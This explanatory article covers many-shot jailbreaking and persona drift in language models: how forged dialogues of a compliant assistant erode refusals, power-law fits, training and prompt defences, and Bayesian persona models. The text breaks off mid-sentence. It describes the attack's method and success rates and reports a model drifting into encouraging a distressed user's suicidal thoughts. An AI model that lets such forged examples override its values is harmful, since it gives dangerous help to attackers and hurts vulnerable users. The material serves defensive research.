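# Many-shot jailbreaking, persona drift and the stability of an assistant's character

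## Assistant characters, refusals and long contexts

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a chatbot to give harmful answers by filling its prompt with examples of an assistant giving them. In persona drift, a chatbot moves away from its usual character during a conversation. In both cases, the text already in front of the model changes what it writes next, while the model itself stays the same. Researchers study the two effects partly because they bear on whether to make a model harmless mainly by training it to decline certain requests or mainly by giving it a character whose values rule out helping with them.

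### Context windows and learning from the prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside it, which stay fixed while people use the model. Anything the model picks up from a conversation must therefore come through its context window, which is all the text it can refer to when it generates a response. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory". Each message and reply stays in the window, so it fills up as the conversation goes on.

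At the start of 2023, a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models.

Models can learn a task from examples in their context window, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each example is a "shot". *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, found that going from a few examples to hundreds or thousands significantly improved performance on a wide variety of tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this ability. The user writes a long fake dialogue in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, and puts a new harmful question at the end. The models that Anthropic tested usually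 refused after a handful of fake exchanges, but tended to answer after a very large number (the company tested up to 256).

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles, code and forum posts. The resulting base model continues whatever document it receives. To continue a story about two rivals for a job, for example, it needs a grasp of grammar and some model of what each rival knows and wants.

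A developer can get a rough assistant out of a base model simply by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having the model write the assistant's next line. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen example conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) recount in *The Persona Selection Model*. Many-shot jailbreaking uses much the same method to opposite effect, and a few hundred examples of the assistant behaving badly can undo its character.

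During post-training, developers fine-tune the network on dialogues, which makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This training encodes the assistant character in the network's weights.

Some of the effects are visible inside the network. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, its activations. Such a list is a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to traits. To find the direction for "evil", researchers have the model write once in an evil manner and once in a harmless one, average the activations over each set of texts, and subtract:

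v = (mean activation, evil texts) − (mean activation, harmless texts)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes its output more evil. Researchers call this steering, and they call the direction v a persona vector. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction that corresponds to how far a model is acting as its default assistant.

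### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that post-training mostly picks out and refines a character the base model could already play. They call this the persona selection model, and they credit the underlying idea, that language models simulate characters, to writers going back to 2022.

The forum edition of the essay *The persona selection model* formally describes how training shapes the assistant's persona. Pretraining leaves the network with a distribution over personas the assistant in a dialogue might have, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples then act as evidence about which one it has. An example in which the assistant gives reply y to message x adds weight to hypotheses that predict y and takes weight from those that predict the opposite. The result is still a distribution, so text in the context window can shift it again.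 On this account, a many-shot jailbreak works by supplying "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests".

The best behavioural evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding questions start to express a wish to harm people. This broader change goes away if the questions in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but writing it implies different things about the writer, and under the theory that implication is what matters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also supports the theory. Assistants fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters took on traits of the characters they resemble.

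Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested whether personas already exist before post-training starts. They looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character in the third person and let the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. This is decent support for the view that post-training selects personas rather than constructing them, though humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Steering also shows only that a direction can produce a trait, not that an assistant's everyday conduct depends on that direction.

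Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is, and two of their observations matter for harmlessness. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document on producing a biological weapon, with no dialogue and so no assistant speaking, the model always changed the subject. Comparisons of networks before and after post-training also show a few internal features that exist only afterwards (under 1% of features in one setting), and these often relate to behaviours such as refusal. The assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or post-training may also install something more like a filter.

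### Two sources of harmlessness

A model might refuse a harmful request for either of two reasons. One is learned refusal. Training has shown the model many requests of a harmful kind followed by a polite "no", and it now produces the "no" whenever it recognises that kind of request. The mechanism can be quite simple, since removing a single direction from a model's activations largely stops it from refusing. The other reason is the character the model is playing. An honest and considerate person would not explain how to poison a neighbour, so a model playing such a person will tend not to either, even without a list of forbidden topics.

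*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, makes a similar distinction between rules and judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder to argue a model out of, but they fail in situations nobody foresaw. The document generally favours cultivating values, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping with mass-casualty weapons, as a "backstop" in case that fails.

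So real models have both, and the contrast is one of degree. Even a "refusal-trained" model has a character, whether or not anyone designed it. The contrast is weaker still if the persona selection model is right, because every refusal in the training data is then also evidence about what the assistant is like. Askell and colleagues worry, for example, that a model that always has to recommend professional help, even where that does the person no good, may come to see itself as the sort of entity that mainly protects itself from blame.

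### What each side predicts

The hypothesis is that a model with a firmly anchored assistant identity stays harmless in long contexts more reliably than one that relies on learned refusals. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* argues more generally that shallow good values may leave a model open to jailbreaks and that a strong, stable character might prevent this, though it says the idea still needs empirical work. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, that values instilled only after pretraining can be a "thin overlay".

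Anthropic's many-shot results show that, in the models it tested, refusal depends on the fake exchanges in the prompt as well as on the final question. The question is just as harmful after five exchanges as after 256, but a long enough series of them can overcome the refusal. Proponents of anchoring expect a model with a settled character to resist this effect better, because it should treat the fake exchanges as someone else's conduct and therefore as weak evidence about its own.

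A sceptic can use the same theory to reply that if the assistant is a distribution that the context keeps updating, then a firm character is a strong prior that enough evidence overturns. Consistency might even backfire, because a model with a strong tendency to stay in character may stay in whatever character the transcript gives it. Marks and colleagues point out that once a reply has opened by agreeing to help, helping is the consistent way to continue.

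The difference between learned refusals and a stable character is clearer in long, ordinary conversations. A learned refusal depends on the model recognising a harmful request, and a conversation that moves by small steps into feeding someone's delusions may never contain one. A stable character would still help in that case. If the character does not hold, the model has little else to stop it from feeding the delusions.

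### Three meanings of "firmly anchored"

Let p(n) be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer after n harmful examples. To call a model firmly anchored could mean any of the following:

- A lower starting chance of harm. The curve begins lower but then climbs as it does for other models, so an attacker needs a longer prompt and gets the same result in the end.
- Slower erosion. Each further batch of examples raises p(n) by less than it would in another model.
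- A limit that erosion never passes. However large n becomes, p(n) stays below some low value.

The same distinctions apply to drift, with turns of conversation in place of examples.

Anchoring that only delays a many-shot attack has much less practical value than anchoring that limits how far the attack can go. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks, the attack needed more examples but still eventually produced harmful answers. Such a delay was useful when context windows held 4,000 tokens, but a million-token window holds 250 times as much text. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law up to hundreds of shots, with no sign of a limit in that range. A limit would be the most valuable kind of anchoring, but it is also the hardest to establish, because every experiment stops at some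 number of examples and very slow erosion looks like a plateau over a short enough range.

### Attacks and drift, tone and harm

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker deliberately forges the assistant's side of the conversation. Persona drift can happen without an attacker, in conversations where the model wrote the earlier replies itself. Lu and colleagues found that drift often begins when users press a model to reflect on its own workings, or when they are emotionally vulnerable. In one of their test conversations, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, drifted steadily from its assistant character while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona, and that building a good character and keeping a model in it are separate tasks.

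A defence against many-shot jailbreaking may do nothing to prevent persona drift. Anthropic had its best results against many-shot prompts by screening and modifying them before they reached the model, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. A drifting conversation contains no forged dialogue for a screen to catch. Accuracy and recall also get worse as the context window fills, so a lapse late in a session may happen because the model has lost track of an instruction, and have little to do with its character.

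A model's manner can also change without any loss of harmlessness. Minder and colleagues define a persona by the traits, values and style that persist in one speaker, and allow that the same person writes formally at work and casually to friends. The values, however, have to stay constant. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes a small Llama model that developers had tuned towards several personalities, including sarcastic, caring and poetic ones. When a user asked each version where to buy steroids, all of them declined, the sarcastic one with a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger. A measure of persona drift might put these versions far apart, yet they were equally harmless on this request. It is more worrying when a model keeps its manner but becomes less harmless. The assistant in a forged many-shot dialogue is typically courteous and glad to help, and a model that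 follows its example can keep an ordinary assistant's tone while answering the harmful question.

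## The many-shot scaling experiments

Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic published the first results on many-shot jailbreaking on 2 April 2024, after privately warning other AI developers, and presented the full paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Researchers already knew that a handful of harmful examples could sometimes sway a model. Anil and colleagues measured the effect as the number of examples rose into the hundreds, and found that it grows along a simple curve. The curve has separate terms for how unlikely a harmful response is at the start and how quickly examples weaken that protection, so it is useful for comparing how well anchored different models are.

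### Building and scoring the prompts

The researchers built each prompt from a large stock of questions with harmful answers. The answers came from an internal model that followed instructions but had received no harmlessness training. The researchers shuffled the pairs into a fake dialogue, added a new question at the end, and sent it all to the target model as a single message. This required API access because consumer products such as ChatGPT offered no way to insert a forged conversation history.

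Anthropic used three sets of test questions. The first, malicious use, has about 10,000 requests for help with things that developers' usage policies forbid. They cover four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The second has yes/no questions from an earlier collection that test for malevolent traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The third has 568 everyday questions written by humans, such as one about buying a guitar. In the forged dialogue, the assistant answers these questions abusively, to test whether the model becomes abusive as well.

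Only the malicious-use set tests refusal in the usual sense. A question about guitars contains nothing to refuse, so a model that answers it with abuse has stopped behaving like its usual self. The personality questions also test the assistant's character more than its refusals, but only weakly, because a one-word answer can follow the pattern of the previous answers while everything else about the model stays the same.

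The researchers scored the results in two ways. The simpler was to let the model reply and count the harmful replies. For the malicious-use questions, Claude 2.0 identified the harmful replies, given about a dozen hand-labelled examples. It matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test replies. Prompts of different lengths ended in the same final questions, so question difficulty could not explain a difference between 16 and 128 shots. The curve describes the second score, negative log-likelihood, which requires the model's probabilities.

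### Results on Claude 2.0

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The table gives the percentage of malicious-use questions that the model answered harmfully. With one, two or four shots, the figure was at most 0.8%.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
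| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anthropic's summary of the Claude 2.0 results is that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256. This is roughly right, but the results varied considerably between settings. On four malevolent traits, the model gave the harmful answer almost every time once it had seen more than 128 examples. On violent and hateful requests, it still did not comply in about three out of five cases at 205 shots. Insults required the fewest examples. The model was abusive in more than half its replies after about 8 examples, and in more than 90% after 256.

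Politeness gave way much sooner than refusal, possibly because safety training concentrates on recognisably harmful requests, and a question about guitars does not look like one. But insulting someone is also easier than writing a plausible disinformation plan, and insulting and harmful replies were judged using different prompts, so the gap is only suggestive.

The malicious-use prompts grew to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers. Three of the four categories clearly support this, with rises of 10 to 21 percentage points between 128 and 205 shots. The rate for discrimination rose by only 3 points. Every figure in the full results is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each category had 256 questions. If so, 3 points is a difference of eight answers. The paper gives no error bars, so it is unclear whether the discrimination curve was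 flattening or the smaller rise was noise.

A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. On 200 requests, a 128-shot attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 31% of the time. The best attack that HarmBench's makers had tried on the same model succeeded 2% of the time. The group thought that 31% might be too low, because some categories in the benchmark have few distinct requests and so supplied few examples for the prompts. The replication is only partly independent, since the company and the model were the same, but it shows that the effect does not depend on one set of questions or one judge.

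### Other models and unfamiliar topics

The researchers also gave the psychopathy questions to Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. With about 128 shots, every model adopted the harmful behaviour at rates close to 100%. Google DeepMind's models were left out because the researchers could not get the probabilities they needed from them. The five models came from four companies with different training methods, so the weakness was not specific to one company's approach. But the questions were an easy test for the attack, and all five models ended near the maximum rate, so it is hard to tell whether some resisted better than others at lower shot counts.

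Examples could work even when their subject differed from that of the final question. When Claude 2.0 was asked about deception, a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples from discrimination alone did not work. In further tests on all four categories, varied examples from other topics usually had less effect than examples on the same topic, but their effect still grew steadily as their number increased.

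This bears on what a model learns from the forged dialogue. If it only copied the content of earlier answers, examples from other topics should help the attack little, however varied. A varied set is better evidence of a general disposition to comply than a narrow one, which could also come from an assistant that complies with only one kind of harmful request. Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, in which each example is evidence about the task or character at hand, predict roughly this pattern.

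In another experiment, the researchers replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" in ordinary conversations with unrelated words and examined the network's activations. They had already found a direction that separates the two normal labels. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for the new labels lined up with the matching ends of that direction. The network used context to identify which speaker was the assistant, and came to represent that speaker much as it normally represents the assistant. This makes it less likely that unfamiliar labels alone would lead a model with a settled character to treat forged turns as someone else's conduct. However, a similar representation need not mean that the model adopts the speaker's values.

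### The power law

Between one and eight shots, Claude 2.0's rates of harmful replies to malicious requests were all close to zero, too low to show whether the examples were having an effect. The researchers therefore also computed how likely the model was to produce specific harmful answers written in advance. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of 50% gives an NLL of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. A higher NLL is safer because it means the model is less likely to produce the harmful answer.

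Suppose a prompt contains the example questions and answers q₁, a₁ to qₙ, aₙ, followed by the final question q\*, and let a\* be the prepared harmful answer. The researchers averaged over many choices of the examples and the final pair:

expected NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

On every task they tried, this average followed a power law in the number of shots n:

expected NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

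The three constants have different meanings.

- C sets how unlikely harmful answers are when there are few shots. If K is zero, C is simply the NLL after one shot.
- The exponent α sets how fast further shots wear this down. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5 that is a cut of about 29% per doubling, and with α = 0 examples would have no effect at all.
- K is the level that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. If K is above zero, the harmful answers stay somewhat unlikely on average, however long the prompt.

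A higher C therefore means a lower starting chance of harm, a lower α means slower erosion, and a higher K means a stricter limit on how far erosion can go. When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the literature calls C the intercept and α the slope. The paper is inconsistent about the intercept, which safety training raises in the text but lowers in one caption, although both passages mean that harmful answers became less likely. In this report, a higher C is always safer.

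An example with invented numbers shows how much more the exponent can matter. Let K = 0, and suppose an attacker needs to bring the NLL down to 1. Setting C · n^(−α) = 1 and solving for n gives

n = C^(1/α)

With C = 10 and α = 0.5, the attacker needs 10² = 100 shots. If the developer doubles C to 20, the attacker needs 20² = 400. If the developer instead keeps C at 10 and halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 10⁴ = 10,000. If K were 1 or more, no number of shots would be enough.

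Raising C can still help. Doubling C multiplies the required shots by 2^(1/α), which is only 4 in this example but would be 1,024 if α were 0.1. Where the curve is already shallow, a moderate rise in C can mean the attack needs more shots than fit in any context window a developer offers. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough for a deployed model with a bounded window. But it worries that attackers can use the same relationship, because combining the examples with another known jailbreak can lower C, which reduces the required shots just as steeply.

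### How well the law holds up

The evidence for the law is that the measurements fall close to straight lines on logarithmic axes in all three settings. The four malicious-use categories have similar exponents although their content is very different. The researchers found the same kind of curve when they gave the base model for Claude 2.0 six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, with examples that showed correct answers instead of harmful ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that the attack relies on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to remove the attack without damaging useful in-context learning.

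The paper also offers a simple mechanism that would produce a power law. Suppose one component of the network averages a signal over all n examples, and the rest of the network produces an answer using only that average and the final question. As n grows, the average settles near a fixed value, and its random error shrinks like 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, and the part that does not cancel depends on the squared error, which shrinks like 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its final value as a power law with exponent 1. That final value need not be complete compliance, because it depends on how the rest of the network responds to a noise-free signal from the examples. Nobody had tested whether real models work this way, and the researchers left that for later.

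Other curves also fit the data. A power law gives an infinite value at n = 0, so it cannot apply to a prompt with no examples, even though the paper loosely describes the intercept as measuring that case. An appendix proposes a "bounded" version, C · (1 + n/n꜀)^(−α) + K, whose extra constant n꜀ keeps the value finite at n = 0. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' theorem to derive a different formula that fits about as well.

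The choice of curve affects one of the paper's more worrying findings, that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn faster in context. The researchers attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger models tended to need fewer examples and have larger exponents. But in the same appendix, a formula in which size changes only the constant term, not the exponent, fit well for an older family of models on two ordinary benchmarks, though it failed on the psychopathy questions. So larger models have steeper curves on many tasks but not all, and an exponent depends partly on the formula fitted to the data. A difference in exponent between two models is most informative when it is large and the range of shots is wide.

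### Why likelihood is not a success rate

It is tempting to read the NLL as the chance that the attack works. It differs from that chance in two important ways.

First, the NLL scores one particular text. The researchers added it up over every token of a prepared answer, so a long answer gets a very large total even when the model gives each word a fairly high probability. On the malicious-use questions the averages were in the hundreds, and an NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability below one in 10^173. At 64 shots the NLL was still of that order, yet Claude 2.0 was giving harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of the questions. This is possible because a harmful answer can take a vast number of forms and the model only has to produce one of them. Yes/no questions have just two possible answers, so there the NLL is a much better guide to how often the model will give the answer being tested.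 An NLL of 1, the invented target in the worked example, would mean a 37% chance of the exact answer on a yes/no question, but on a long answer it would mean that the model was close to reciting the text.

Second, the NLL averages logarithms, which gives great weight to the questions a model resists best. For example, a model that gives the harmful one-word answer with probability 90% on one question and 0.01% on another has NLLs of 0.1 and 9.2, which average about 4.7. A model that gives the harmful answer with probability 0.95% on both questions has the same average. Yet across the two questions, the first model gives the harmful answer 45% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time.

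The order of the two steps also matters when comparing results across papers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses power laws for attackers who try the same request many times. There, researchers average the success rates before taking the logarithm, which gives 0.8 instead of 4.7 for the first of the two models above. The horizontal axis also shows the number of attempts instead of the number of examples, so exponents from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

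Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, call the NLL a proxy for the probability of a bad response, which seems right. It is sensitive enough to show the examples' effect long before the model gives any harmful reply. But showing that a model has become safe also requires counting harmful replies.

### Training against the attack

The researchers used the curve to study what safety training changes. They first measured it at successive points in ordinary post-training, during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example dialogues, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own replies and the training process rewards the better ones. In both stages C rose and α did not fall. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer at any given number of shots, but additional examples still weakened its resistance at much the same rate.

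Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model's predictions in general, which would make most prepared texts less likely even if the model had become no safer. The researchers checked for this by rescaling the model's probabilities. The best rescaling lowered C slightly, by far less than training had raised it, so most of the increase did not come from sharpening.

They then trained models specifically against many-shot prompts. For the supervised version, they wrote dialogues with 1 to 10 examples, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and ended each with a benign reply. They tested the result on prompts of up to 30 examples. C rose again, and α barely changed. Benign examples no longer made benign replies more likely, apparently because the model had already learned to give them. Harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely, so the training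 had changed the model's default without making it less responsive to evidence against it.

The reinforcement-learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. Many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples replaced the usual harmlessness prompts, and a preference model, which scores replies, penalised harmful ones. The outcome was the same, even when the researchers varied the share of many-shot prompts up to half of the training mix. They also saw no significant shift in K. In these experiments, training lowered the starting chance of harm but did not slow the erosion or put a limit on it.

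This is the paper's most important result for the question of anchoring, but it also has the weakest evidence. Anthropic concludes that such training will not protect a model against arbitrarily long prompts, but the targeted supervised tests stopped at 30 shots, so the conclusion extrapolates well beyond the data. The training prompts were even shorter, and a model that has only seen ten bad examples followed by a good reply may not have learned what to do after a hundred. Ackerman and Panickssery, who trained a small Llama model on prompts with up to 65 examples, did find that the slope flattened. Anthropic's researchers left open the possibility that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might do better. Character training could be one, though they did not test it.

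### Warnings and sample refusals

A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it, without changing the model. Anthropic tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, with attacks of 8 to 205 shots. The first, called In-Context Defense, puts 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. The second puts a paragraph before the attack warning the model that the coming question might try to trick it into violating its values, and adds a one-line reminder after the final question.

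At 205 shots, the sample refusals reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warning reduced it to 2% and remained effective at all the lengths tested. The paper's main text says these figures come from the deception questions, but its appendix describes 256 questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is close to the average of the four categories at 205 shots (59%) and well below the figure for deception (73%).

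The sample refusals may have had little effect because 20 good examples cannot outweigh 205 bad ones. The researchers noted that a defender might add more refusals as the attack grows, but thought it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. Position may also explain the result, since all the refusals came before the attack, whereas part of the warning came after it, directly before the model's reply. The experiment changed both the kind of text and its position, so it does not show which made the difference.

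Later work suggests that a sample refusal's effect depends on its position in the prompt. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, attacked the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32 examples and succeeded 63.5% of the time. A single sample refusal reduced this to 58.0% at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% at the very end, after the harmful question. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the undefended attack succeeded only about 10% of the time. Sample refusals at the start lowered that rate by less than one percentage point, while one at the end more than halved it.

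If one well-placed refusal can cancel dozens of harmful examples, the examples have evidently suppressed the model's tendency to refuse rather than erased it, and a little recent text can restore it. That is encouraging for developers who control what goes into the prompt. It is less encouraging about the model itself, which the harmful examples can still jailbreak when the prompt contains no such refusal.

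Such defences could also make a model refuse harmless requests or perform worse on long documents. Anthropic did not measure these effects for its warning and said that someone should. Chen and colleagues found that the refusal at the end of the prompt did little harm. On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the Llama model's refusal rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

### Old models and no contrast in character

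All five models in the cross-company comparison date from 2023, and developers have since had years to train against the attack. Newer models vary widely in how they respond to it. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to as many as 128 examples. The figure of 128 shots for every model therefore applies to the 2023 models, not to language models in general. Outsiders also cannot fully repeat the original experiments, because much of the data and most of the models are proprietary.

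A more basic problem for the question of character is that no models differed mainly in how firmly their developers had established one. The five models from four companies differed in almost everything, including size, training data and safety methods, so even a clear ranking would not have revealed the cause. The models of different sizes shared a training approach but differed in ability. The successive snapshots from post-training came closest to a controlled comparison, since each series followed one model. But they compared less training with more training of the same kind, which taught helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together.

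A proper test would train two versions of the same base model, one mainly through refusals and one mainly through character, until both were equally unlikely to do harm with no examples in the prompt. Researchers could then compare how the two curves fall as examples are added, but they would also have to check how well each version learns harmless tasks from examples. If the exponent for harmful answers reflects a general ability to learn from context, a model could have a low exponent simply because it is bad at learning from its prompt.

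## Bayesian accounts of why demonstrations work

The power law describes how quickly harmful examples weaken a model's resistance, but not why they work. The most developed explanation comes from the idea behind the persona selection model, that examples are evidence that shifts the model's starting probabilities (its prior) for the assistant's possible personas. Several groups have turned this idea into formulas and compared them with real models. The formulas separate a harmful persona's starting probability from how strongly each example counts as evidence for it, and character training might change either.

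### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose the assistant has one of two personas. Persona H complies with harmful requests, and persona A, the ordinary assistant, declines them. Let x stand for all the examples in the prompt. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H once the model has read them:

P(H | x) = P(H) · P(x | H) / P(x)

The same holds for A. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(x):

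P(H | x) / P(A | x) = [P(H) / P(A)] · [P(x | H) / P(x | A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the first bracket on the right is the prior odds. If the n examples are independent of each other once the persona is fixed, the probability of the whole series is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(xᵢ | H) / P(xᵢ | A)]

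Each term in the sum is the evidence from one example, and it is positive when H is more likely than A to produce that example. If the log odds are L, the probability of H is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so the two personas are equally likely when L is zero.

For example, suppose H starts with a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which is log odds of −8, and each harmful exchange is ten times as likely under H as under A. Each exchange then adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log odds of H. The probability of H is 25% after three exchanges and 77% after four.

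*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to models that read images as well as text. In this version, refusals in the prompt count as evidence for the safe persona, which reduces the sum. Examples of the same kind of harm partly repeat each other, so the formula also subtracts something for each similar pair. It predicts more harmful answers as harmful examples accumulate, and the researchers found this in all seven models they tested. This result supports the formula only weakly, because almost any account of in-context learning predicts the same.

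They also tested the assumption of two personas by recording the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, under different sets of examples. Two clusters described the activations better than one, three or four. But the clusters may reflect different kinds of text in the prompts rather than different personas.

### Diminishing evidence and the flip

Four examples are far too few for a model like Claude 2.0, which still refused most malicious requests after 32. The simple formula overestimates the evidence because it counts the hundredth example as fully as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, correct for this. They assume that the nth example contributes an amount proportional to n^(−d), where d is between 0 and 1. Adding up these contributions over N examples gives a total that grows roughly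 as N^(1−d). Their full formula is

log odds = b + g · N^(1−d) + a · m

Here b is the log prior odds and g sets how heavily the examples count. The last term describes steering with a multiple m of a persona vector, and a is the model's sensitivity to it. (An intermediate equation in the paper has a reversed sign, which would make harmful examples reduce harm, but the final formula follows correctly from the derivation.)

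The researchers write α for the constant called d here. It is different from the exponent α in the many-shot power law, although they took the idea of a discount from that law. Raising that exponent makes examples erode resistance faster, whereas raising d makes evidence build up more slowly. Well past the point where H becomes the more likely persona, the new formula also makes the NLL of the harmful answer fall much faster than any power law does.

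In a simple case, again with invented numbers, d = 0.5 and there is no steering, so the log odds are b + g√N. The table gives the resulting probability of the harmful persona.

| Shots | b = −8, g = 1 | b = −12, g = 1 | b = −8, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.0006% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 144 | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% |

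H becomes more likely than A when g√N exceeds −b, or equivalently when N exceeds (b/g)². In the first column, that threshold is 64 shots. Moving b from −8 to −12 makes the harmful persona about 55 times less likely at the start but raises the threshold only to 144 shots. Halving g instead raises it to 256.

The difference matters more with a large context window. A million-token window would hold roughly 3,000 exchanges the length of Anthropic's malicious-use examples. To delay the flip beyond 3,000 shots by changing only the prior, a developer would have to lower b to about −55, a starting probability of around 1 in 10^24. If b stayed at −8, cutting g to a seventh of its value would be enough.

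In this formula, the flip eventually comes however strong the prior, because the total evidence keeps growing without limit even as the contribution of each new example shrinks towards zero. Only a prior of exactly zero, or evidence whose total stays below the amount needed to overcome the prior, would prevent it.

Bigelow and colleagues call the change in behaviour sudden. In the first column, the probability of H rises from 5% at about 26 shots to 95% at about 120. The rise looks steep on a chart with a logarithmic axis, but someone adding examples one at a time would see it happen gradually. It is sudden mainly in comparison with the long stretch beforehand, when an evaluator who only counted harmful replies would see almost none.

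### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of yes/no personality questions on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each set has 1,000 questions, and "yes" is the persona's answer to half of them, so a model could not match the persona just by always giving the same answer. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength over 29 values. For each combination, they averaged the model's probability of giving the persona's answer over 100 random prompts.

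They fitted the formula's four constants to the resulting 725 averages per set. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data and at 0.97 with the shot count at the flip. Results were similar on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

These results are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they provide little evidence about very long prompts. The researchers held out steering strengths rather than shot counts, so the fit had already used data from the whole range of 0 to 128 examples at other strengths. They also chose questions on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples, so the tests could not show whether some behaviours level off below that. A one-word answer is also much easier to obtain than detailed help with a harmful request.

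More surprisingly, steering shifted the log odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained, as the formula requires. Steering away from a persona therefore works like a stronger prior against it. In the first column of the table, a shift of −4 in the log odds would delay the flip from 64 shots to 144, exactly as lowering b to −12 does. (Activation capping, which limits how far activations can move instead of shifting them by a fixed amount, would need a different term.) The equivalence holds only for moderate steering. With stronger steering, the model's answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples.

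### What post-training changed in Llama

The formula of Arora and colleagues makes it possible to ask which of its constants a given kind of training changes. For a model choosing between a harmful task and everything else, it amounts to

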